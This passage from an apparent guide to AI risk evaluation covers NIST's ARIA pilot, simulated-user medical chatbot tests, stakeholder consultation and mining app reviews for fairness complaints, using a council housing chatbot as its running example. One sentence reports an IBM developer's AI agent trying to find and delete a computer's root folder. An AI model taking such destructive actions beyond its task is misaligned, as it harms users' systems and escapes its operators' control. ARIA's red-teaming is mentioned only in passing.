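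The other test replaced the participants with simulated users. The researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each chatbot. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

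The simulated patients also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two to three points higher on average for the level of care, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong, whereas people's results varied.

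A likely reason is that the simulated patient had the whole scenario in its instructions and reported it competently, whereas a person might forget to mention that a headache came on suddenly or think it unimportant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a related criticism of medical benchmarks, most of which start from a case that somebody has already organized. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

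Simulated users are still useful for finding out what a system fails to cover. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses them to test chatbots that explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital. The researchers remove the clinical details from the simulated patient's knowledge before questioning it, so its correct answers have to come from the conversation. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, covered only about 70 per cent of the required topics, weighted by importance. A chatbot that leaves out a warning when talking to a cooperative, attentive simulated patient will probably leave it out for a real one. The council could run such a test overnight and fix the problems it found before testing with tenants, but it would still need to test with tenants even if the results were good.

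### NIST's ARIA pilot

The medical trial compared one kind of test with another after the fact. NIST has tried to build the comparison into the evaluation by putting each system through scripted tests, attacks and ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, ARIA 0.1, for which five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models.

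Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for more serious ones.

| Task | What the application should do | The risk it stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Giving out protected information, such as details of dangerous biological materials |
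| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit a person's diet and allergies | Working less well for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Stating false information with confidence |

Testing with television spoilers lets NIST examine how an application withholds information without handling anything dangerous. But someone who wants to know how a series ends will probably give up sooner than someone who wants to make a weapon, so the results are better evidence of how the withholding mechanism works than of how much danger the application poses.

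Every application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, an engineer ran a short script, with eight prompts for the meal planner and five for the route planner. One meal planner prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for a person with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to get the applications to break their rules, for instance by inventing a landmark. Field testers began with a free conversation on any topic, then planned their own meal, trip or viewing, and kept going until they felt they had what they needed.

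The field testers then filled in a questionnaire, in which they rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was and said whether it had conflicted with their dietary needs, revealed a spoiler or been untrue. They also rated how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but this measured only their intentions, and nobody checked what they ate. This weakness is common in the field. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice also relied largely on intentions.

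Seven trained annotators read the 508 conversations and made 1,582 sets of judgements. NIST (2025) counts it as a violation if an application reveals something forbidden or withholds something permitted. Violations were often hard to judge. In one group of 741 judgements, annotators found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times and could not decide 111 times.

### How the risk scores work

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST turns these answers into a score. It calls the structure a measurement tree because many answers are combined into a few summaries, which are then combined into one number.

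1. NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher means riskier.
2. It summarises the answers to each question across conversations.
3. It combines the questions into one score from annotators and one from users. Model testing has no user score, because no user takes part.
4. It averages the two to get a score for each level of testing.
5. It takes the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

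Using the highest level prevents a good result in one kind of test from cancelling out a bad result in another. NIST published full scores for three of the applications.

| | Route planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
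| Field testing, users only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each did a different task. The differences within a column are more useful because they concern a single application. The route planner scored worst under attack, the TV guide in ordinary use, and the meal planner in the scripted test, so an evaluation with only one level would have missed the highest score for at least two of them.

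The meal planner's 6.30 is based on very little evidence, as Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They offer three possible explanations for why it did much better with field testers: the testers may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The third seems plausible, since the script asks for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". Finding out which explanations are right would require reading the conversations.

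Field testers seemed to see less risk than annotators in the route planner and the meal planner, and more in the TV guide. These gaps depend heavily on how NIST combined the answers. The TV guide's user score of 5.00 is the median, or middle value, of five numbers: 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. Their average is 3.33, below the annotators' 3.58. The testers complained that the application was not much use, which a developer could not learn from either figure alone.

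For the other two applications, much of the gap comes from a question that only annotators answered, which asked whether a reply contained unneeded information. Its score was about 7.4 for all three applications, so it barely distinguishes between them. Without that question, and with ordinary averages for the users, the route planner gets 2.34 from annotators and 2.33 from users, and the meal planner gets 2.92 and 2.46. The same changes put the TV guide's user score above its annotator score again. It would be unwise to conclude from these scores that users generally underestimate risk.

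Annotators scored the meal planner 5.12 for out-of-date information in the field test, while users scored it 2.03 for inaccuracy. This difference may be informative, although the questions differ and the route planner shows no such pattern. People can't easily tell that information is old, and tenants reading last year's deadline would have the same difficulty.

The user scores came from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. If a problem affects one user in 20, there is a 38 per cent chance that none of 19 testers will encounter it. A pilot of this size can find problems to investigate, and it shows that the three levels can give different results for the same application, but it can't establish how common a problem is. Greenberg and colleagues advise against ranking models by scores that don't yet include any measure of uncertainty. A supplier couldn't use a good score as a certificate either,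 since the programme does not test for oversight or certification purposes, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for organisations that want to plan evaluations of this kind.

### Slow harms, missing users and people who never use the system

A twenty-minute conversation and a questionnaire on the first day cannot show whether, over a year, people will come to depend on a chatbot, stop checking its answers or lose the habit of asking anyone else. ARIA's rules exclude some of these effects, because Schwartz and colleagues required every application to return to the same starting state for each session, so it could not adapt to a person over several weeks. They describe long-term study as important for future evaluations.

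The council could keep its pilot group for six months and contact the same tenants several times. Ideally, it would keep a comparison group for the same period, because calls to the advice line may fall for other reasons. Even so, most organisations will not delay a release for a harm that takes two years to develop, so they will have to keep looking for it afterwards.

The people in a trial also differ from those who will use the product. Bean and colleagues recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and matched the groups to the UK population on several characteristics. The participants were not necessarily typical in other ways. People who sign up for online studies are comfortable typing into a text box, and these participants were only imagining their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it less well or take the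 advice more seriously. The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once a system succeeds with these.

The tenants most likely to lose money because of a housing chatbot may be those who have never used the council's website. The council could recruit them in the housing office waiting room, pay them for an hour and let them ask about their own claims. A caseworker would check every answer before they leave. Ten such tenants might reveal more than a hundred confident ones, though recruiting and testing them this way would cost more per person than an online panel.

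User trials miss people who are harmed by a system they don't use, however many testers are recruited. A landlord waiting for late rent doesn't use the chatbot, and neither do the tenant's children or the caseworker who handles the appeal. Field testers can report only what happened to them. The council could track some effects through its own records, by counting late claims and appeals among the tenants in the pilot, but it would first need to know which effects to count. It could find out by asking landlords and caseworkers.

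## Consulting builders, experts and affected people

A landlord who waits three extra weeks for rent may phone his tenant or start eviction proceedings. The council can't tell which from the chatbot's logs, so it has to ask landlords, and do so before release if their answers are to affect the design.

The contractor's engineers know where the software differs from its plan, and outside experts know what has gone wrong elsewhere.

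### A consultation step by step

The team starts by listing everyone who builds, runs or uses the chatbot, then asks each of them who else would notice if it went wrong. A caseworker might name the officer who hears appeals, and a tenant might name the daughter who fills in her forms. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) distinguishes active stakeholders, who can shape the system, from passive ones, who only live with its results. The team notes how much each person could lose and how much say they already have. It should first invite people who have a lot to lose and no say. If they can't speak for themselves, as with a tenant's small children, the team needs somebody who can speak for them, such as a family support worker.

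Recruiting through a notice on the council's website will mostly reach people who already use the website. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) consulted a harder group to reach, homeless people in a US county, about an algorithm that ranks applicants for housing. They recruited through outreach workers and charities that these people already knew, offered a choice of places to meet, and paid each participant $60 for a session that lasted 108 minutes on average. A charity may send the clients it gets on with best, so it is safer to recruit through several.

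The organisers then explain to tenants what the chatbot will do, what it will record, who can correct it and what happens to a claim if the chatbot is wrong. A printed conversation that contains a mistake is probably the quickest way to show this. Tenants don't need to know how a language model works. The organisers should also say which decisions are still open, so that nobody spends time arguing about one that the council has already made.

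People usually say more when asked about events than when asked about attitudes. "What did you do the last time the council sent you a letter you didn't understand?" will get a fuller answer than "Do you trust AI?" The situation that the organisers describe also strongly affects which risks people name. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), people named very different risks when the same failure occurred in two situations. Within one situation, they tended to name the same risks whether or not the researchers had described a failure. One participant had asked AI for recipes before, but would not do so when cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. The council should describe several situations, such as an eviction notice, a new baby and a move from another city, because each is likely to bring out different worries.

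People rarely state a concern in a form that an engineer can act on. The team has to work out what event and what harm the person is worried about, then check with them that it has understood. The table shows how the team might do this for the housing chatbot.

| Concern | Risk that the team records | What the council can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenant expects the chatbot to fob her off | It keeps answering a tenant who has an eviction notice and never passes her to the advice line | Send it 50 messages that mention eviction and count the transfers |
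| A landlord says he will never know what it told his tenant | The tenant and landlord work from different dates, and he starts proceedings | Give tenants a dated copy of each answer to forward |
| A caseworker fears that she will get the blame | A tenant claims late on the chatbot's advice, and the caseworker has no power to accept the claim | Decide before release whether wrong advice excuses a late claim |
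| A charity suspects a plan to close the advice line | Calls fall, the council cuts the line's hours, and tenants who cannot type lose their only help | Have councillors decide on the line's future and publish the decision |

Only the first of these calls for a software test. A team that starts from a technical list of risks could easily drop the other three. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that no such list is neutral, and that a taxonomy organised around the system may direct people towards technical safeguards. It makes sense to write the risk down in the speaker's terms before categorising it.

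Finally, the organisers tell each participant whether the council has changed something in response to her concern, is testing it, or has rejected it, and if so why. Organisers often skip this step. A county worker told Kuo and colleagues that she remembered homeless people coming in to discuss the algorithm before its launch, "but I didn't hear anything about follow up after that". A tenant who hears back can also point out that the council has fixed a different problem from the one she described.

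### Interviews, workshops, stories and panels

| Method | What happens | Good for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | One person talks with a researcher, often for an hour or more | Experiences that people would not share in front of others | Nobody else can add to an answer or dispute it |
| Workshop | A small group lists and discusses risks | Problems where one job hands over to another | Senior or confident people can dominate |
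| Scenario writing | Participants write short stories about life with the system | Consequences that unfold over months or years | It favours people who write easily |
| Illustrated storyboard | Drawings show how the system works and leave a panel blank for the participant | People who read little or know nothing about AI | The organisers choose which decisions to draw |
| Citizen panel | A cross-section of residents hears evidence, often over several days, and makes recommendations | Trade-offs that politicians have to settle | It is expensive, and few members may have direct experience of the service |
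| Delphi study | Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own | Comparing the severity of known risks | The search for agreement can bury an unusual concern |

Workshops are the fastest way to get a long list of risks. In the eight workshops that produced Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, groups of four to seven AI practitioners each listed about 30 risks in an hour and 45 minutes. But a workshop would be a poor way to consult a caseworker together with the tenant whose claim she decides, because the tenant has good reason not to criticise her.

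Kuo and colleagues met people one at a time and carried their ideas between sessions. After a homeless participant had commented on a part of the algorithm, the researchers showed them anonymous comments from county workers and charities and invited a reply. This gives people some of the benefit of a discussion without putting them in a room with someone who has power over them. It takes far longer than a workshop. The researchers recorded about 38 hours of sessions with 21 people.

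The choice of method also depends on what the council still has to decide. Interviews with caseworkers are enough to find out which leaflets go out of date. But whether to replace part of a telephone service with a chatbot is a political question, and a citizen panel has a better claim to represent residents than a dozen volunteers. An organisation may also need more than one method. The hazard analysis of text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model*, for example, drew on workshops with artists and interviews with people who had worked on such models.

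### What builders raise, and what they leave out

Builders can identify risks that outsiders would not guess, such as a planned nightly update that nobody wrote. Whether they mention these risks depends partly on how their employer rewards them. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people between June and August 2022 who assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. The interviewees worked at six companies, four of which had formal ethics review teams or programmes.

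The interviewees usually began by mapping harms, alone or with colleagues from other fields. They read about the effects of related technologies, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through questions their company had written. Many also wanted to involve affected communities, but did so only when time and money allowed. Engineers separately tested for bias and other faults, designing new tests for each project. Managers tended to examine how a product team worked, for instance by reading its documents and checking how it evaluated its model.

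The interviewees did not agree on what counted as a social or ethical risk. Some defined it as harm to users or society, some as a breach of the company's published AI principles, and some as a violation of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harms and engineers in terms of failures. On the council's project, an engineer might report that the search returns an old document while a caseworker reports that tenants could lose benefits, without either noticing that they had found the same risk. Still, many interviewees wanted to keep the definition loose, because a strict one might exclude harms that only a new technology could cause.

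The incentive to launch products was a more serious obstacle. Product teams earned credit for releasing features and research teams for publishing papers, so both could see a risk review as a delay. An ethics analyst said it was hard to get product teams to fix problems "because they just want to launch the product". Another interviewee described teams that tried to assess risks without guidance and worried about their liability if they got it wrong.

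Most of these complaints are about fixing risks rather than noticing them. But the interviewees also said that companies with optional reviews applied them unevenly, and a team that skips its review may miss risks the review would have found. The interviews are limited as evidence because they were with specialists, mostly at large multinational companies, and confidentiality restricted what some could disclose.

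Companies have become better organised since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Earlier studies described a few individuals improvising, while recent ones describe dedicated staff, routine fairness tests and internal databases of failures that users have reported. Yet more than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The evidence is mainly what practitioners say about their jobs, as 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

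In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the risks of AI agents. Each developer chose the principles that seemed most worrying for their product, such as privacy or reliability, discussed related risks, and then ranked five risks by importance.

The developers were good at naming risks close to the product. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate results, 16 mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal or company information. The security team had noticed one developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. The developers paid less attention to wider effects such as lost jobs. They ranked risks by whether a failure would spoil the agent's work, put off users, break a regulation or upset a client. One had postponed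 dealing with the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

Twenty-two of the 35 developers said that safeguards added engineering costs, and nine cited time pressure. Fifteen described risks they saw as somebody else's responsibility, often because another team had built the component. All 35 worked for one company and had already tried to address such risks, so developers elsewhere may raise fewer risks. The questions also concerned risks to each developer's own product, so they would not have encouraged discussion of unemployment.

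For the council, this suggests asking the contractor's engineers in private and having someone who is not responsible for the launch date collect the answers. A useful question is what they would check first if a tenant complained next month, because they can then mention a weak spot without having to call the product unsafe.

### Experts and the public

Experts who work on AI in general can rank large categories of risk, but they know little about any one service. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world. The risks they judged most severe were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, competition between developers, and false information. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The people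 they considered most vulnerable were largely different from those they held responsible, which is a good reason not to let the responsible organisations identify risks alone.

The council could use such a ranking to check that it has not missed a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks. For risks specific to housing benefit, it needs other experts, such as a welfare lawyer or a debt adviser.

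Members of the public seem to worry about different things than experts do. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, participants often mentioned environmental damage, which earlier research had not found to be a major public concern about AI, and they tended to treat physical dangers as more severe. But they were responding to everyday situations, while the Delphi experts were judging AI as a whole, which explains some of the contrast.

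In a 2022 survey, which Deng and colleagues summarise, Jakesch and colleagues put the same questions to AI practitioners, a representative sample of the US population and a sample of online workers. The public prioritised transparency, accountability and privacy more than practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public and the online workers leaned towards safety and privacy. The survey compared values rather than specific risks, but it shows that builders cannot assume users share their priorities. For example, a team might spend its last week before release testing fairness when its users are more concerned about who can read their messages.

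### ECHO: from a bias to the harm people expect

People who know about a bias may still disagree about what harm it would do. Tantalaki and colleagues designed ECHO, a four-stage method, to collect judgements about harm before anyone builds the system.

1. A language model suggests stakeholders for a particular use, and the researchers choose among them.
2. The model writes a short scenario for each kind of bias, and the researchers address it to each stakeholder in turn.
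3. People read a scenario and pick up to two harms from a list.
4. The researchers put the results in a grid called an ethical matrix, with stakeholders as rows and biases as columns. Each cell holds the harms that at least half the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half.

The trial used scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring to present five kinds of bias: unrepresentative training data, poor stand-ins for what the system should measure, a model design that fails some groups, unrepresentative tests, and uses the system's designers had not planned. The respondents were 251 students at two European universities, mostly aged 18 to 25 and studying science or engineering. Each attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, then judged two scenarios. GPT-4 judged all the scenarios, and Tantalaki and colleagues pooled its answers with the students'.

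| Role | Most common harms in disease diagnosis | Most common harms in hiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient or job applicant | Worse health and well-being | Lost opportunities |
| The person's social group | Stereotyping | Demeaning treatment and stereotyping |
| Developer | Worse health and well-being | Lost opportunities and extra work |
| Hospital or company | Worse health and well-being | Lost opportunities and loss of services or benefits |

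The harms that respondents expected depended heavily on the domain. When a model's design failed some patients, 80 per cent expected worse health or well-being, and 40 per cent expected alienation. For the equivalent fault in hiring, they expected lost services and opportunities. The system's role also mattered. When a hiring system made decisions on its own instead of assisting staff, 56 per cent thought that its developer would lose control over it, a harm that a list written only for applicants would omit.

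The links between particular biases and harms are much less certain. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the choice of harms depended on the bias in each of the eight combinations of role and domain. The evidence was strong for one, patients' social groups (p = 0.001, meaning that differences this large would arise about one time in a thousand if the bias had no effect). Four more passed a lenient threshold of 0.10, which the researchers chose for exploration. Within those five combinations, they singled out 23 of the 205 possible links between a bias and a harm. Chance alone would produce about ten at the threshold they used for individual links.

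One of the 23 connects unrepresentative training data with violence against the developer of a hiring system. About 17 people judged that scenario, and two of them (12 per cent) picked violence. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents picked violence when the scenario contained none.

A fixed list of harms also shapes the answers. At least half of the respondents said that most kinds of diagnostic bias would damage the hospital's "health and well-being". Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to its reputation, but the list had no entry for reputation, and the students may have been thinking of the patients. The researchers also left out harms to society as a whole, including environmental damage, because such harms are hard to trace to one design decision.

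The students were imagining most of these roles. They have been patients and may have applied for jobs, but probably few have run a hospital. ECHO is therefore an easy way to draft questions for a consultation, but its results are not testimony from affected people. The council could use it to learn that landlords and tenants might expect different harms from the same outdated leaflet, then ask some landlords about those harms.

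### A housing algorithm with a doubtful goal

The algorithm that Kuo and colleagues studied had been in use for more than two years. The county had too few homes for its homeless residents and used the algorithm's score, from 1 to 10, to decide who joined which waiting list. The algorithm calculated the score from a person's administrative records by predicting three outcomes over the next 12 months if the person stayed homeless: more than four emergency room visits, at least one publicly funded stay in a mental health ward, and at least one jail booking.

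The county chose this design because officials worried that its earlier questionnaire forced applicants to relive traumatic experiences. The questionnaire asked whether they had exchanged sex for money or carried drugs for someone.

Kuo and colleagues consulted four county workers, five staff of charities and other services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The researchers drew eight short comic strips, one for each stage of the system's development, from the choice of task to the handling of feedback. Each strip told the story of a fictional applicant and ended with a blank panel and an open question, such as how the county should judge who is most at risk. The researchers showed participants what the county had chosen only after they had answered. Because the applicant was fictional, participants could talk about their own lives without having to say that they were doing so.

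Several participants objected to the goal. They thought the three predictions measured how much trouble or expense a person caused, rather than how much the person was suffering. One service provider said, "we're measuring more financial cost to systems that have power". A county worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". One example, also from a county worker, was a man who had gone to the emergency room every week and then stopped because he had moved out to a tent. His health was probably worse, but his record would look better. Others mentioned people who avoid hospitals after bad treatment there, free clinics that keep no records, and young people who have not been homeless long enough to have a file.

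A performance test could not show this problem, because testers would compare the algorithm's predictions with later records of hospital visits, ward stays and jail bookings. An algorithm that predicted all three perfectly would pass, but it could still put the man in the tent near the bottom of the list.

The study shows that the goal was doubtful, but not how many people the algorithm ranked wrongly. The county could find out by asking outreach workers who haven't seen the scores to assess a sample of people with low scores. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) supports the participants' suspicion of the records. It reports that frontline staff in Toronto use their own judgement about what to record so that clients can get the services they need, which makes the data harder to use for building models.

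The participants disagreed about whether the system should consider race. One service provider said that a system that ignored race could not be fair, while a homeless participant who identified as African American saw no need to consider it. Some participants rejected the idea of ranking people for housing at all. No test can settle these disagreements, but a county that knows about them can make its choice openly.

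### Objections to consultation

Organisations often hear from the people who are easiest to reach. One of the specialists Rismani and colleagues interviewed named "Who is it in a room?" as among the biggest challenges in assessing risk, and Deng and colleagues report that companies struggle to recruit marginalised users, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Paying people and recruiting through charities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. But a group doesn't have to be representative to identify a risk, since one caseworker who knows that a rule changed in April is enough. The council needs a representative sample when it wants to know how many tenants share a concern, and it can run a survey for that.

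Consultation also tends to come too late. Deng and colleagues found that companies usually involve users after settling a product's main features, and mostly through intermediaries such as user researchers. Consultation can technically start earlier, since a comic strip can show a proposed design as easily as a finished one. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a fraud-detection model before trying it on live applications. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, one of Kuo's co-authors, recommended involving people who know the field before development begins, when the organisation is deciding what would count as success. Early participants have less to react to, so the council should plan a second round for when it has a working version.

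People without technical training can give useful criticism of an algorithm when its design is explained to them clearly. Kuo and colleagues turned technical reports into drawings, and people with no knowledge of AI then criticised the choice of predictions, the data and the rules for overriding a score. Many officials doubt that such people can contribute, and county workers told the researchers that this view was common among their coworkers. The county had told its own staff little about the algorithm too, since one worker said that her supervisor had been told not to ask how the developers calculated the scores. Preparing explanatory material takes work, and a buyer can do it only if the supplier discloses the design, so the council should require disclosure in the contract.

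Consulting a well-informed group may still change nothing, which critics call token participation. Holstein said that frontline workers and community members who take part in AI projects can rarely shape how an organisation measures success. In the county Kuo and colleagues studied, service providers could propose changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year, but lost that opportunity when the algorithm replaced it. Better drawings do not give participants influence, so the organisation has to commit itself beforehand, for instance by promising a written answer to every concern and naming an official who can delay the release. At the same workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed advisory councils drawn from affected groups. Consulting people who have no power may still reveal risks the first time, but they have little reason to come back if they see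 no result.

Many worries that seem too vague to test, such as "it will fob me off", become testable once somebody asks what the person expects to happen, as with the tenant's eviction notice. Others remain hard to measure, and organisations are tempted to drop them. Givens described how New York City required audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When campaigners asked why the law left out disability, they were told that such discrimination would be too hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued that some information about a potentially serious risk is much better than none. For example, a dozen interviews with disabled applicants could show that a timed video test shuts some of them out, though not how often this happens.

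The council doesn't need tenants to predict how a language model will fail. People find it hard to foresee what an unfamiliar technology will do, and even specialists have this difficulty. One of those Rismani and colleagues interviewed said that work on the newest systems came with "no road map". Engineers and testers can describe possible failures, and tenants can say what they would do next. A tenant who says she would stop opening letters if the chatbot told her that everything was in order has identified a serious risk without knowing anything about the software.

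General-purpose systems are the hardest case, because a model may have a billion users and thousands of uses, and its maker cannot consult everyone it might affect. Deng and colleagues add that when several organisations supply the components of a system, each has trouble seeing who its work will reach. It is more realistic to consult separately for each important use, and to give most of that work to the organisation that knows the people involved. The council can talk to its tenants, and a hospital that uses the same model can talk to its patients. The model's supplier would need a way to collect what they learn, since a tenant and a patient may both have been harmed by the model's tendency to give confident answers about dates.

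## User reviews, ratings and complaints

A council can consult a few dozen tenants about a chatbot, but thousands of people may give feedback on a product once they use it. They post reviews in app stores, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and complain to the company. Because they aren't answering set questions, they can raise problems that no tester or interviewer thought of.

*Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2026) surveys 37 studies published since 2012 in which researchers searched app reviews for ethical concerns. The smallest study used 500 reviews and the largest 626 million. Many focused on privacy and security, and far fewer on fairness, accountability or safety. Sorathiya and Ginde think researchers have favoured the concerns that are easiest to measure technically. A team looking for damage to people's health or income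 will therefore have to develop more of its own method than a team looking for privacy complaints, which can borrow a tested one.

### From reviews to risks

One person can read a few hundred complaints in a day, but a team needs software to find the relevant ones among millions of reviews. This work usually has six steps.

1. Collect the reviews, with their dates and star ratings.
2. Filter out duplicates, reviews too short to be useful and, often, languages that the team cannot read.
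3. Label a sample. Two people separately mark whether each review concerns the harm in question, then settle their disagreements.
4. Train a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled sample to flag similar reviews. A language model with written instructions can do the same job.
5. Group the flagged reviews by the similarity of their wording.
6. Read reviews from each group, and write down the event and the harm that they describe.

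Reading the reviews and complaints is the last step and takes the most judgement. A tenant might write that she lost three weeks' money "because of this thing" without explaining what went wrong, so staff still have to trace the loss to an old leaflet.

Few user reviews raise ethical concerns. *The Best Ends by the Best Means* (Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán, 2024) collected 5.9 million reviews of ten popular apps, including Uber, TikTok and Zoom, and only one review in the first random sample of 50 raised such a concern. To find more, the researchers built a list of 109 keywords over nine trial rounds. In the last round, 30 per cent of the reviews that matched the list were relevant. Reading the reviews also led them to add nine concerns, such as scams, identity theft and addictive design, to the framework they had started from, which was published in 2011.

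Tjikhoeri and colleagues also found that reviews with ethical concerns were longer than others, had lower star ratings and got more votes from other users. A team that filters out long reviews to reduce processing will therefore lose some of the most detailed complaints.

### When most flags are wrong

Because relevant reviews are rare, most of the reviews that even a good classifier flags can be irrelevant. If 1 per cent of 100,000 reviews concern a particular harm, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 900 relevant reviews and 4,950 irrelevant ones.

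| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews about the harm | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other reviews | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, which is about 15 per cent. There are 99 other reviews for every relevant one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than the harm itself does. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If b is the share of reviews that concern the harm, c the share of those that the classifier catches and w the share of other reviews that it wrongly flags, then:

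share of flags that are right = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Even if a classifier caught every relevant review, only 17 per cent of its flags would be correct. Reducing wrong flags helps far more. If the share of irrelevant reviews wrongly flagged (w) fell from 5 to 0.5 per cent, about 65 per cent of flags would be correct.

A keyword search helps by raising b, the share of reviews reaching the classifier that are relevant. If b is 30 per cent, about 89 per cent of the same classifier's flags are correct. This assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same on the filtered reviews, which may be harder to judge. The search also misses every complaint that uses none of the keywords.

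Even at 15 per cent precision, the classifier helps someone looking for examples, because it cuts the number of reviews to read from 100,000 to 5,850. But counting every flagged review as a complaint would make the harm look nearly six times as common as it is.

### Fairness complaints about 108 apps

Rezaei Nasab, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Concerns in App Reviews*, carried out all six steps on a large scale. They collected nearly 18 million reviews of 108 Android apps that use AI, from photo editors to finance apps. After removing very short reviews and those not in English, they had 9,475,506. They searched these for words related to fairness, and people labelled 2,605 of the matches, of which 1,132 were complaints about fairness. They defined such complaints broadly, including those from users who felt that an app treated them differently because of their language, gender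 or phone, or who found its decisions inconsistent or unreasonable.

The researchers tested ten kinds of classifier. GPT-3 found the most fairness reviews in the labelled set, but only 63 per cent of the reviews it flagged were fairness reviews. The researchers chose a simpler statistical model that flagged fewer reviews wrongly. It flagged 91,974 of the 9.5 million reviews, just under 1 per cent.

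To check the result, two of the researchers read 400 flagged reviews and 400 unflagged ones. Of the flagged reviews, 355 (89 per cent) did concern fairness, a much higher share than the classifier's results on the labelled set would suggest. In its best test on that set, it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the reviews that did not concern fairness. At that rate, if 1 per cent of all reviews concerned fairness, only about one flag in six would have been right. The classifier probably did better here because every review in the labelled set contained a fairness-related word, which made the irrelevant ones much harder to rule out than most app reviews.

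The paper also reports that the classifier caught 95 per cent of the fairness reviews, but this figure holds only for a sample in which half the reviews were flagged. Judging from the paper's figures, about 18 of the 400 unflagged reviews in that sample concerned fairness. If those 400 were typical, the classifier missed about 420,000 fairness reviews among the 9.4 million it did not flag, and caught roughly one in six of the total. Because this estimate rests on 18 cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 270,000 to 660,000. Any team can estimate how many reviews its classifier missed by reading a random sample of those it did not flag.

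Software then sorted the flagged reviews into ten groups. The researchers dropped two groups whose reviews had little in common, read the 30 most typical reviews in each of the others, and merged groups that overlapped. This left six types of concern. They also read 2,248 replies from app owners to the complaints.

| Type of concern | Example from a review | Causes that app owners gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
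| Different quality on different devices | iPhones have a dark mode and Android phones do not | Copyright; some features are harder to build for one platform |
| Language discrimination | The app does not support Urdu | The user's phone lacks the font; the user has overlooked a feature |
| Unfair or opaque treatment of users' own content | A creator with 38,000 followers now gets fewer than 200 views | Owners rarely gave a concrete answer |
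| Gender and racial discrimination | The photo filters seem to be only for girls | Software faults, including mistakes by AI models |
| Biased censorship and promotion | The app is intolerant of opposing political views | Software faults; outside rules and restrictions |
| Unfair advertising and subscriptions | A paying customer still gets advertisements | The cost of development; another company handles payments; the user has missed the instructions for cancelling |

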